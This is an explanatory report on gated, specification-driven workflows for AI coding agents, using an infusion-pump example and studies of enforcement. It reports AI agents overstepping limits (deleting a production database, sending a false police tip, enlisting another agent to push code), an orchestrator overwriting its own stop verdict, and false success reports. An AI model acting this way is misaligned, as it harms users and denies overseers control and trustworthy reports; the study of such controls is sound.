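In this invented example, a hospital pump delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets in millilitres per hour. The bag contains 2 mg of the drug per millilitre, and the pump's drug library allows at most 10 mg per hour, so the highest permitted rate is 5 mL per hour. A hospital reports that a nurse who wanted to raise a running infusion from 3.0 to 4.0 typed 40 by mistake, and the pump accepted it. At that rate the patient would receive 80 mg per hour, eight times the limit.

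In the analysis stage, the agent may read the code but not change it. It writes this note:

> The pump checks the maximum dose when an infusion starts, but not when a nurse changes the rate of a running infusion. The fault affects every drug that has a limit. If the pump cannot read a drug's limit during an infusion, should it still let the nurse change the rate?

The agent should not answer that question itself. If the pump blocked all changes, a nurse could not reduce a dose that was harming the patient. The company's clinical safety lead decides that the nurse may lower the rate but not raise it. The safety lead and an engineer then approve three acceptance criteria, each starting from an infusion running at 3.0 mL per hour.

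| Criterion | The nurse enters | The pump must |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Above the limit | 5.1 mL per hour (10.2 mg) | Stay at 3.0 and show a dose warning within one second |
| 2. At the limit | 5.0 mL per hour (10 mg) | Change to 5.0 |
| 3. Limit unreadable | 3.1, then 2.9 mL per hour | Refuse 3.1 with a warning, then change to 2.9 |

The second criterion guards against a crude fix. A pump that refused every change would meet the first criterion but would be useless.

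For the planning stage, the agent drafts a plan, and the engineer corrects and approves it:

> The agent may change only three files. It will change `rate_change.c` to run the dose check before applying a new rate, change `dose_check.c` to report a missing limit separately from an excessive dose, and create `test_rate_change.c` with tests for all three criteria. All other files are off limits, including the drug library, the alarm code and the existing tests. The agent will write the tests, run them on the old software, and then make the fix. Computers store many decimal numbers inexactly, so the check might reject a dose exactly at the limit. To avoid this, the code will compare doses in whole micrograms. The previous approved version will stay ready for technicians to reinstall if the change has to be undone.

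The agent then receives the criteria, the plan and permission to edit the three files. While making the fix, it notices that the warning screen cuts off long drug names. The code for that screen is not in those files, so the agent records the problem and leaves it alone. Even a one-line correction could introduce a fault that none of the planned tests would catch, because nobody has planned to test the warning screen for every drug.

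| Validation evidence | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | Fails: the pump changes to 5.1 | Passes |
| Criterion 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Criterion 3 | Fails: the pump changes to 3.1 | Passes |
| Existing tests | Pass | Pass |
| Changed files | None | Only the three permitted files |

The test results come from the test program and the list of changed files comes from the repository, so the gate does not rely on the agent's own account. The failures on the old software show that the new tests can detect the original fault. Finally, nurses try the new version on a pump connected to a container of water. They make typing errors on purpose and see whether they understand the warning. A named person then decides whether the change may go to release, and the company assesses whether the change needs a new submission to the FDA.

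### A gated workflow in practice

The pump example assumes that the agent keeps to its three files. Abdo and Brom examined the logs of a real workflow with similar rules in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026). The user approves four documents in turn: a record of the main decision, a specification, a plan and a task list. A reviewer agent, which can read files but not change them, checks each document against a fixed list of defects. The main AI model, called the orchestrator, then gives each task to a new "executor" agent. The executor receives only that task and a list of files it may change. Like the agent in the pump example, it is supposed to record other problems without fixing them.

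Before each round of work, the orchestrator lists every file in the project folder with its size and last-modified time. After each block of tasks, it makes a new list and compares the two. The round should stop if a file has changed and no task declared that change. Nearly all of these rules are instructions to the same model they restrain, whereas the agent cannot bypass the controls in the Consort framework.

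The study covers nine features in seven projects from September to the end of October 2026. The features included a numerical solver, a test of a trading strategy and a video-analysis program, but five of the nine produced books, a research dossier or a paper. Where full transcripts survive, almost all the work ran on Claude Opus 5.

The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks. Nearly all the unfinished tasks belong to two long book revisions that the authors had interrupted or were still working on, so the 50% completion rate is not a success rate. In the other seven features, the agents completed 225 of 227 tasks.

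In its first reviews, the reviewer agent reported at least one "blocking" defect in 15 of the 20 documents and logs for which reports survive, including every specification and every task list. It often objected to technical claims without evidence, subjective acceptance criteria and tests that nobody could run as written, which are the kinds of faults an early gate should catch. However, Abdo and Brom did not check how many of the findings were real defects. The reviewer returned a clean report in only five of 111 reviews, although its instructions described a clean report as the usual result, so it may have been too critical.

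The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of its 247 file checks.

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks flagged | Rounds the check stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud-synchronisation program | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| A test command that rebuilt other files | 1 | 0 |
| An executor that ran an extra check and left files behind | 1 | 1 |

The check stopped work four times, once because an agent had exceeded its task and three times because of false alarms from file synchronisation. Frequent false alarms can be dangerous because they teach people to dismiss warnings. After the two stops in one project, the authors told the orchestrator to carry on without asking them at each step.

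The true number of undeclared changes is higher than 11. When Abdo and Brom read all the entries, they found others that the orchestrator had recorded as clean, including its own work outside any task. The check also could not detect changes to files outside the project folder, or a second change to a file that an earlier task in the round had declared. The executors generally kept to their permitted files but broke other rules. In one feature, an executor rewrote code nobody had asked it to change and deleted temporary folders without the required confirmation.

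### The misread approval

In one case, during a book revision, the orchestrator asked the authors whether to keep the original figures in a chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. They replied with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc.", which did not answer the question. The orchestrator treated the reply as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the list that the authors had already approved.

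The reviewer agent pointed out that the four additions lacked the authors' approval and that one of them would make the executor settle a question that the task should have settled. It rated the problem "serious", one step below "blocking". The orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them to executors within two minutes, without asking the authors or requesting another review.

The file check did not flag the replacement because the orchestrator had declared it in the new tasks. The check tested only whether a change was declared, not whether it was approved. When the authors discovered the new figures, they objected and ordered the orchestrator to restore the old ones. The check flagged that correction because no task had declared it.

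The orchestrator recorded that the round should stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change that entry to "yes, continued". The script changed the wrong row, so the original verdict survived, but the work continued. Four minutes later, the orchestrator checked the next block without having heard from the authors.

In this case the orchestrator interpreted the approval, amended the plan, checked compliance with it and kept the record. A company could reduce the risk of misreading an approval by having people approve a specific version of the task list, so that adding a task cancels the approval. GitHub has a similar option for pull requests, which cancels approvals when someone pushes new code.

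Abdo and Brom acknowledge the study's limits. They designed the workflow and were its only users, and their own paper was one of the nine features. Claude Code both wrote and analysed the logs, and no second person checked how it had classified events. There was no control group, so the executors may have kept to their files because of the written list, because of the check, or because the model would have done so anyway.

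### Does a stated boundary keep an agent inside it?

An earlier experiment provides the missing comparison for written boundaries. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests and looked for actions the user had not authorised. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing temporary files, project notes and the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent would delete the temporary files and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

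The researchers prepared 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether the request stated what the user had authorised. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model | Out-of-scope runs with the statement | Out-of-scope runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |

The effect goes in the same direction in all three models, but its size is uncertain. The 76 scenarios were a hand-picked pilot set, which Qu and colleagues think overstates the average effect. When they also varied the wording, the files and other details, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. In a follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), about one in five harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions. The researchers designed those scenarios to provoke such behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how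 often it happens in ordinary work.

Qu and colleagues concluded that if a request spells out the boundary, a test measures whether the agent follows the text, not whether it can work out the boundary itself. Following the text is still useful to a company that wants to control an agent. A list of permitted files takes little effort to write and probably helps, but it covers only what its author thought to include. For example, the pump's plan limits which files the agent may edit but does not forbid sending the source code to an outside website.

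The product running the model also affected how often it acted out of scope. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing.

### Following a whole list of instructions

An approved plan usually includes instructions as well as a list of files. For example, the agent may have to reproduce a fault before fixing it, run certain tests or report the commands it used. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow such instructions. Their benchmark has 358 programming tasks from real repositories, with 2,836 constraints in total, and examines both the finished code and the steps the agent took.

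Claude Opus 4.8 in a program called Cline did best of the 19 combinations of model and tool. It met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but it satisfied every item on the list in only 19.0% of tasks. The second figure is lower partly because each task has about ten items to check, counting rules about their order and priority. The agent passed 69% of all items, so if its failures were independent, it would pass a list of ten about 2% of the time (0.69<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.02). The higher actual figure suggests that its failures were concentrated in some tasks. The score is also strict, because an agent fails the whole list if it breaks a minor rule to obey one with higher priority.

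Constraints did not noticeably stop agents from finishing their work. When Zhu and colleagues added them, task completion rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points across the 14 combinations in the main comparison. But the finished work often broke the constraints. Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the tasks, and in at least 24.6% of all tasks its code worked but failed some item on the list. A gate that only ran the functional tests would have let all of that code through.

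Agents followed limits on what to change more often than rules on workflow or reporting. Across the same 14 combinations, which did not include Opus 4.8, they met 66.6% of the limits on what to change, 50.1% of the workflow rules and 41.0% of the rules on output and reporting. These figures are approximate because an AI model judged many of the items, and in a sample it agreed with human engineers 89.4% of the time. Even so, the low score for reporting means that an agent's closing summary is poor evidence of what it did, so a gate should get its evidence from test results, command logs and the repository.

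### Does this bring back heavy documentation?

Many software teams abandoned long specifications because they were slow to write and soon out of date. Specification-driven development could repeat this mistake faster, with agents producing documents that nobody reads. Agarwal and colleagues found some support for this worry in interviews with 21 practitioners, discussions on Reddit and 266 active public repositories.

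Most practitioners who used these tools read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on them. Colleagues may have discussed the specifications elsewhere, but approval is a weak check if the approver has not read the specification.

The code and the specification can come to disagree in two ways. Suppose a specification says that a login expires after 30 minutes. If the agent builds 60, it has departed from the specification. If the team later chooses 60 and forgets to update the specification, the document is out of date and may mislead the next agent that reads it. An automatic comparison can detect the mismatch, but a person must decide which version is right. An estimated 77.6% of the specifications contained implementation details, such as function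 names, which go out of date whenever somebody reorganises the code.

Most practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not prove that the code was better.

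Working with agents still differs from the old approach in important ways. An agent can draft a specification in minutes, and most specifications are short. The typical repository in the study had 19 of them, each about 670 words long, or about three minutes' reading. Most describe a single change rather than an entire system. Royce's main complaint about the single-pass method was that testing revealed a bad design only after it had become hard to fix. If an agent can build the change the same afternoon, the team finds out much sooner. Some practitioners then discard the specification and keep only the acceptance tests.

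Writing a specification may help mostly because it makes developers think through the task. Agarwal and colleagues propose testing this with three groups of developers. The first would write a specification and give it to the agent, the second would write one and withhold it, and the third would write none. If the first two groups did equally well, the document would add little for the agent, although a reviewer could still use it to judge the result.

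Until someone runs such an experiment, the strongest case is for short documents that contain what a gate needs: acceptance criteria, limits on what the agent may change, and decisions that only a person should make. Most of the practitioners who wrote or checked the acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. This is only an association, and it doesn't show whether the tests were any good.

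Teams also have to decide which changes to handle this way. Most tool users in the study decided by size, writing specifications for large new features but not for small tasks or bug fixes. The infusion pump's dose check, a bug fix of a few lines, would then get no specification. Other practitioners decided by how serious a failure would be, as aviation and medical regulators do. By that rule, the dose check would get the full set of documents, while a large redesign of the pump maker's recruitment page might need hardly any.

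## Is it enough to tell an agent the process, or must software enforce it?

Abdo and Brom instructed their orchestrator to stop when a check failed, but when the decision was left to it alone, it mostly continued. A company could phrase such an instruction more firmly or move the decision into a program that the model cannot change. The program takes more work to build, so it matters how much it improves on a firmer instruction.

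### Three modes of enforcement

Hartman (2026) argues in *Introducing Consort* that tools for specification-driven development differ mainly in what the agent can ignore once the specification is written, and distinguishes three modes of enforcement. Hartman developed Consort and works at the data company Databricks, so the comparison is not neutral.

| Mode | How it works | Example | What the agent can still do |
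|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Rules in the prompt | superpowers, a set of written methods for coding agents | Ignore a rule or edit the tests |
| Front-loaded structure | A careful specification and plan, then trust | GitHub Spec Kit | Depart from the plan once it starts coding |
| Controls the agent cannot edit | Programs that order the steps, protect the tests and record the results | Consort | Write bad code, but not skip a gate |

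Abdo and Brom classify their own workflow as persuasion. Persuasion changes behaviour, as Qu and colleagues found with stated boundaries, but the effect can fade during a long session. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports experiments with 12 models. One model, Mistral Large 3, still followed every instruction to do something, but its obedience to prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth. Repeating the prohibitions early enough restored obedience. Writing more rules may not help because, as *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues, each new rule eventually competes with the others for the model's attention.

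One product can combine several modes. While Hartman was revising the paper, the BMAD Method gained a program that controls the order of the work and blocks it if test coverage or quality is too low. Only a person can waive the block.

### How Consort works

Consort's orchestrator is an ordinary program, not an AI model, so nobody can talk it into skipping a step. If the online shop used Consort to fix its double charges, the work would go roughly like this:

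1. Agents in separate roles write the specification and a list of tests. A person approves both, and Consort freezes them with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change.
2. The orchestrator makes a temporary copy of the shop's real database. The copy shares storage with the original until something changes, so even a large database takes little time to copy.
3. One agent handles the tests and another writes the code. They start with a test that fails, write code until it passes, and then tidy the code.
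4. The orchestrator runs the tests on a fresh copy of the database. It records a pass only if the test program reports one, whatever the agent claims.
5. If the tests fail, the agent gets a limited number of attempts to repair the code, but may not touch the tests. After that, the problem goes to a person.

People also decide at other gates, from intake to deployment, and the orchestrator waits for their approval at each one.

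The fourth step guards against false reports of success. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to review 32 programming sessions by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Seven of the reviews flagged unreliable checking or reporting, including final reports that tests had passed when the log showed failed build checks.

Consort's protection of the tests has limits. When a new feature makes an old test obsolete, Consort allows a special step that changes only that test, so the protection depends on correctly identifying obsolete tests. Hartman also describes the tests as read-only in one place but says in another that Consort "caught and flagged" attempts to weaken them, which would be detection rather than prevention.

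Hartman hypothesizes that Consort produces better software and proposes an experiment to test this, which nobody has run yet. The experiment would give the same model the same features to build under each framework. Researchers would then count the defects that passed the framework's own gates but that independent tests caught, and the tests that agents had deleted or weakened. They would also compare maintainability and cost.

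### A protocol with permission tokens

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) proposes a more general approach, in which a team writes its process in a formal language and a program called the engine carries it out. A protocol has several parts, which the infusion pump can illustrate.

Each mode limits which tools the agent can use. In producer mode, the agent can edit and test the pump's code but has no tool for merging it. In reviewer mode, it can approve and merge the code but not edit it. The engine runs one mode at a time, and a person has to start the next. Only the pull request passes between modes, so the software enforces separation of duties.

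**Validators** are programs or AI models that check a task before the agent starts or the result after it finishes. Each returns "pass", "warn" or "blocker", and the protocol sets how many must pass.

**Tokens** are signed permissions to carry out one task, once. The engine issues a token only after enough validators have passed the task, and the tool that hands out work will not run without one. The agents do not have the signing key, so they cannot create tokens themselves.

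Blockers stop the work. A warning sends the agent back for another attempt, and becomes a blocker if the agent uses up its attempts. The engine then issues no token, regardless of the other validators' results, and a person has to decide what happens next.

A strict gate can also stop good work. In a simulation with five validators, one faulty validator that always returned "blocker" stopped every sound task. Prifti and colleagues accept this because a person can see a halt and investigate it, whereas a missed defect goes unnoticed. A team can let a new validator report without blocking work until it has proved reliable.

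### What the theorem guarantees

Prifti and colleagues prove that in any properly formed protocol, a validation precedes every task, and no agent can skip, reorder or override it. The proof covers each of the engine's rules and shows that none can break this property. It assumes that agents cannot forge signatures, reach tools outside their mode, or act except through the engine. If an agent finds another way to run commands, the guarantee no longer holds.

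The theorem guarantees that the validation step takes place, but not that the validator judges well. In the team's main experiment, the language required a validator before each task, but the researchers did not want a check at that point, so they declared one that passes everything. The step took place every time and examined nothing. As with SOC 2 approvals, a complete record does not show that anyone checked carefully.

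Prifti and colleagues also modelled how failures add up over a longer pipeline, assuming that the agent introduces a defect in 10% of stages.

| Stages | Failure rate if the agent only has instructions | Failure rate with enforced validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 45% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 91% | 31.8% |

If each stage has a 10% chance of a defect, the chance of five clean stages with instructions alone would be 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, and the model lowers it further because early mistakes can spoil later work. With enforcement, three validators together miss about 6.6% of defects, since they tend to miss some of the same ones, and the agent fails to repair a tenth of the defects they catch. The failure rate per stage is then 0.1 × (0.066 + 0.934 × 0.1), or about 1.6%. More than half of these failures are halts that a person can see. Over five stages, about 3.3% of projects would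 ship a hidden defect and 4.7% would stop.

The model is built to favour enforcement because it assumes that an agent with only instructions never catches its own mistakes, whereas real agents often run tests and fix what fails. The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but only an experiment can show how large the advantage is in practice.

### The SWE-bench experiment

Prifti and colleagues ran such an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects with tests that the agent cannot see. They compared three ways of delivering the same method, which was to make the smallest change that fixes the reported problem and leave unrelated code alone.

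- **Bare:** the agent received only the bug report.
- **Written instructions:** the agent also received the method in its prompt.
- **Executed protocol:** after the agent made a change, an AI validator checked that it was small and in the right place. If not, the engine sent it back, up to four times.

The agents used the cheaper Flash or the stronger Pro version of the model DeepSeek-V4. The last two columns below give the protocol's gain in percentage points, with the *p*-value in brackets. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05.

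| Model and sample | Tasks | Bare | Instructions | Protocol | Gain over bare | Gain over instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, sample 1 | 94 | 59.6% | 55.3% | 69.1% | 9.5 (0.064) | 13.8 (0.004) |
| Flash, sample 2 | 96 | 49.0% | 53.1% | 66.7% | 17.7 (0.0002) | 13.6 (0.015) |
| Pro, sample 1 | 98 | 50.0% | 52.0% | 72.4% | 22.4 (<0.0001) | 20.4 (0.0001) |
| Flash, sample 3 | 191 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 67.0% | 16.7 (<0.0001) | 16.7 (<0.0001) |

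The statistical tests are paired, so they use only the tasks that one group solved and the other did not. If the protocol made no difference, each group should have solved about half of those tasks.

Written instructions made no significant difference in any of the four runs. The protocol did significantly better than written instructions in all four, and significantly better than the bare agent in three. In the fourth, its 9.5-point gain over the bare agent was not significant. Prifti and colleagues summarise the gain as 14 to 22 points, which excludes this result.

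They then tested whether the engine mattered. On the largest sample, they added a plain loop with the same validator and retries but no engine or tokens. It solved 59.7% of the tasks and the full protocol solved 60.7%, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.90). The bare agent solved 49.7% and the agent with written instructions 49.2%. The benefit therefore came from running the check and sending the work back. The plain loop was also software, and it ran the check whether or not the agent would have chosen to, so the experiment supports having a program run the process. It does not show that tokens improve the results.

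The size of the benefit is less certain than the *p*-values suggest. For this comparison, the researchers scored the same sample again, and the protocol's result fell from 67.0% to 60.7%, while the other two changed by about a point or less. This reduced the protocol's gain over the bare agent from 16.7 points to 11.0. Prifti and colleagues attribute this to differences in the scoring environment and say that comparisons within one scoring pass are unaffected, but the gap between the groups still changed from one pass to the next.

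The experiment had no human gates. The engine ran in an advisory setting, where a failed check led to another attempt, never to a halt. Prifti and colleagues point out that a benchmark without people cannot reward a gate for stopping the work. If a gate halted a dangerous change to the pump, the run would score as a failure, just as it would if the change had been released. Measuring the value of that halt would require data from real use.

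### How much comes from extra attempts?

The loop also gave the agent more attempts. The agent retried between 40% and 90% of tasks at least once, depending on the run, while the other groups had no retries. A fairer comparison would include an agent that gets as many attempts but not the validator's criticism.

Other studies show that retries alone can help a lot if something reliable identifies a good answer. The base model in *FC-SWE* (2026) solved 27.9% of its tasks with one attempt and 48.1% with up to four. The benchmark's own tests checked each of those attempts, whereas the validator in Prifti and colleagues' experiment never saw the hidden tests. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 72.6% with one attempt. With three attempts, it would have solved 80.6% if a perfect judge had picked the best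 one, but it solved only 74.3% when the model picked.

Criticizing an agent's failed attempt does not always help much more than letting it retry. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents up to six attempts at computer-control tasks. None of the three tested methods for giving agents written lessons from their failures consistently beat retrying without them.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) comes closer to separating the two effects. Sharma took rules, such as which tools to use and where new files belong, from the documentation of 12 software projects and turned them into 788 automatic checks. An agent running GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 bug fixes under three conditions. An AI critic and the automatic checks could each send the work back up to five times.

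| Condition | Broke none of the checked rules | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Written rules and an AI critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Written rules and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The AI critic had the same number of rounds and did not help, so extra rounds cannot explain the whole benefit. Precise feedback, such as the name of the broken rule and the line that broke it, seems to matter. The rule-following figures overstate the benefit of the automatic checks, because Sharma used the same checks to guide the agent and to score it. People who reviewed a sample of the violations that the checks had found in the existing code agreed with about 83% of them. The benefit for bug fixes is small (13 more bugs fixed out of 300), but it was measured with independent tests and is statistically significant.

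Another doubt is that the protocol may partly have made up for a weaker setup in Prifti and colleagues' runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved more tasks in Zou and colleagues' basic setup, which had no loop, than in any of those runs with the protocol. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different agent programs and selections of tasks.

Prifti and colleagues also emphasise that the cheap model with the protocol beat the strong model without it, by 69.1% to 48.9% on the tasks that could be scored in both runs. This is weak evidence that a good process can replace a better model, because the cheap model had already beaten the strong one on that sample without any process, by 59.6% to 50.0%.

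### When the process doesn't help

Enforcement depends on an agent capable enough to use the feedback. Prifti and colleagues' failure model predicts that enforcement adds less as the agent gets weaker, because an agent that usually fails will usually fail on a retry too. They then tested gpt-oss:20b, a much weaker model, on 99 tasks. It solved 9.1% with neither instructions nor enforcement, 19.2% with written instructions and 14.1% with the enforced protocol. Written instructions helped this model significantly, unlike the stronger ones. The protocol did not significantly beat either alternative, and the agent used up every retry on 47 tasks.

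The content of the process also matters, because a company that enforces the wrong process will get its bad effects every time. An earlier protocol led the agent to write a specification before fixing each bug. The agent solved fewer bugs as a result, because the specifications encouraged larger changes, which succeeded less often. The researchers then switched to a protocol that rewarded small changes. They give no figures for the earlier version, and the finding may apply only to bug fixes, where the bug report already describes the problem. It is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' study, in which developers mostly skipped specifications for small fixes.

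### Which rules can software enforce?

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a layer of ordinary code that sits above existing coding agents. It starts a phase only after the previous one has ended. If agents changed files during a phase, it will not end that phase until a security scan finds no problems. After three failed repair attempts, it calls in a person. In tests, it caught all 45 deliberate violations, which included altered files, forbidden tools and dangerous commands. Madatha stresses that the violations were built to be caught, so the tests show that the controls work as designed but not that software teams do better with them.

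Some of Madatha's rules still depend on the agent. The system can link a requirement to its code only if the agent reports which files it changed for that requirement. If the agent edits a file without reporting it, a comparison flags the file only after the edit. Any program under the same user account can also read the key used to sign one of the system's records, so an agent with access to that account could forge the signature. Prifti and colleagues' theorem assumes that agents cannot do this.

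*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares limits enforced by software with limits stated only in prompts. In 14 runs, one agent translated parts of a large physics program from Fortran to C++ and another reviewed the code. The open-source program CodeScribe enforced the limits in one version of this setup, while Claude Code's agents had them only in their prompts. Claude Code's agents often exceeded the limit of 30 steps per pass, and one reached 67. No agent under CodeScribe exceeded it.

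| Loop and model | Runs | Files translated per run | Cost per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits, Opus 5 | 3 | 12 to 15 | $0.95 to $1.07 |
| Prompted limits, Opus 5 | 2 | 13 and 15 | $1.88 and $1.18 |
| Enforced limits, Sonnet 5 | 2 | 3 and 3 | $1.94 and $2.09 |
| Prompted limits, Sonnet 5 | 1 | 3 | $1.12 |

With Opus 5, enforcement lowered the cost but did not increase the output. With the weaker Sonnet 5, the enforced version cost more per file, partly because the agent kept trying commands that CodeScribe blocked. The comparison used few runs, and the two programs differed in other ways, such as how they reused earlier text to save money. The evidence that code keeps agents within a limit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saves money.

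An enforced limit that is too tight can also make agents less successful. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), agents' success rates ranged from 63.0% to 82.4% depending on how many tokens the software let them use. Telling the agents their budget had no more effect than adding a meaningless sentence to the prompt.

Dhruv and colleagues also limited how far agents could work ahead of their reviewers. Agents translated files in groups of about five, and could not start a new group while three finished ones awaited approval. Only a person could record an approval. CodeScribe protected the approvals file from the agents, but Claude Code's agents had unrestricted access to the command line, so for them the rule about approvals was also only an instruction.

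Neither kind of limit could make up for a gap in the specification. One Fortran file defined four levels of numerical precision, and the specification gave no rule for expressing them in C++. Some agents used real number types, while others wrote plain integers as placeholders. Both versions passed every test because the translated code never used the definitions. Only the first Claude Code run, with its limits in the prompt, flagged the file for a person to review. Dhruv and colleagues now recommend that people handle any file that does not fit the specification.

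## What can an agent do before its work reaches a gate?

Even a gate that an agent cannot skip checks only what the agent submits. Suppose an agent at the online shop tries to reproduce the double charge before fixing it, and its working folder contains the key to the live payment account. It sends two test payments, and a real customer pays twice. The agent then writes a correct fix, so the tests pass and a colleague rightly approves the pull request, but neither check covers the payments the agent sent.

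A fault in finished code usually does no harm until release, so reviewers have time to look for it, and the team can release the change to a few customers first. But a command takes effect as soon as the agent runs it. The command may not appear in the pull request, which lists changes to the code and not the steps that led to them. Only a control that acts while the agent is working can prevent harm from a command.

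### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs whole applications. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr, was using it in what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them. It still deleted data from the live production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

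The freeze covered every change, but it was only an instruction, and the agent still had working access to the live data. A release gate could not have prevented the deletion either, which was not part of any release.

The damage was limited because the data could be restored. The agent at first reported that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work". A company that believed the agent might have given up on data it could still recover.

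Replit then began to separate development databases from production ones automatically. Fortune (2025) also lists better rollback and a planning-only mode among the new safeguards. The separation matters most because an agent without access to live data can't delete it, even if the agent ignores its instructions.

### Real websites in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

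In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's rules prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention submitting other forms.

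The run had no finished product to review, so the list of prohibitions was the main safeguard, but it didn't cover the false tip. A rule against submitting any form would have covered it, and a technical block on submissions would have been safer still.

Longer lists would do less for most of the other cases, because the restriction already existed. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic classes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

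A record of an agent's actions limits harm only if a person or program reads it soon enough. The damage in Philadelphia was small because the website had marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's controls did not stop the tip. The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and called the delay "unacceptable". *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases were found in a review of transcripts that began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened.

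Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all the cases to be minimal. As Rijo points out, it did not publish how many incidents occurred or in what share of runs, so nobody outside the company can tell how common they are. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring works. The new tools blocked every case in the report, but the company already knew about those cases.

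### An agent that asked another agent

Anthropic also runs an agent that investigates faults in its live systems. Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the agent has three permissions: reading production logs, writing new documents and posting in company channels. It can work out the cause of a fault and sometimes write a fix, but it cannot deploy one.

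After an upgrade to its underlying model, this agent contacted another Claude agent on Slack without anyone telling it to. The second agent could write code, and the first asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the request.

The gate worked even though Anthropic had not foreseen the route, because it applied to the change itself and not just to the agent that started the process. That was possible because the action was a code change awaiting review. If the second agent had been able to restart servers or delete records directly, the request might have taken effect without anyone reviewing it.

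An agent that can post messages can, in effect, use the permissions of any other agent that acts on them, even though posting looks like the most harmless of the three permissions and all three look modest. A company therefore has to assess its agents as a group. Clinton concluded that the boundary should limit what an agent can access and do, and should not depend on a model's instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. The timing supports this, since the agent's behaviour changed with the new model while its instructions may have stayed the same.

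### Controls that act during the work

OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that programmers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. The agent gets a copy of the code and whatever it needs to run the tests, so a mistake damages only the copy. Limits on memory, disk space and processing time stop a runaway program from using up the machine's resources.

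A sandbox has to be set up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a search through transcripts of recent evaluations. Where the company had used its sandbox tools, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had taken advantage of configuration mistakes in sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised outside systems. Companies should therefore test a sandbox's isolation before relying on it.

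Restricting an agent's network access limits where it can send data. Anthropic's programmers run their agents on remote virtual machines that can reach only an approved list of addresses. One reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a bug report or a web page. If the agent follows them, it still cannot send the company's code to an unapproved address. The infusion pump's plan did not forbid sending the source code elsewhere, and the same restriction would close that gap.

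Each agent also needs its own account, which no person or other agent uses. An agent that borrows a programmer's account can do everything the programmer can, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. With a separate account, the company can give the agent less access and shut it off without locking anyone else out. OWASP recommends credentials that last only for the current task, and warns against letting an agent pass all its permissions to the helpers it starts.

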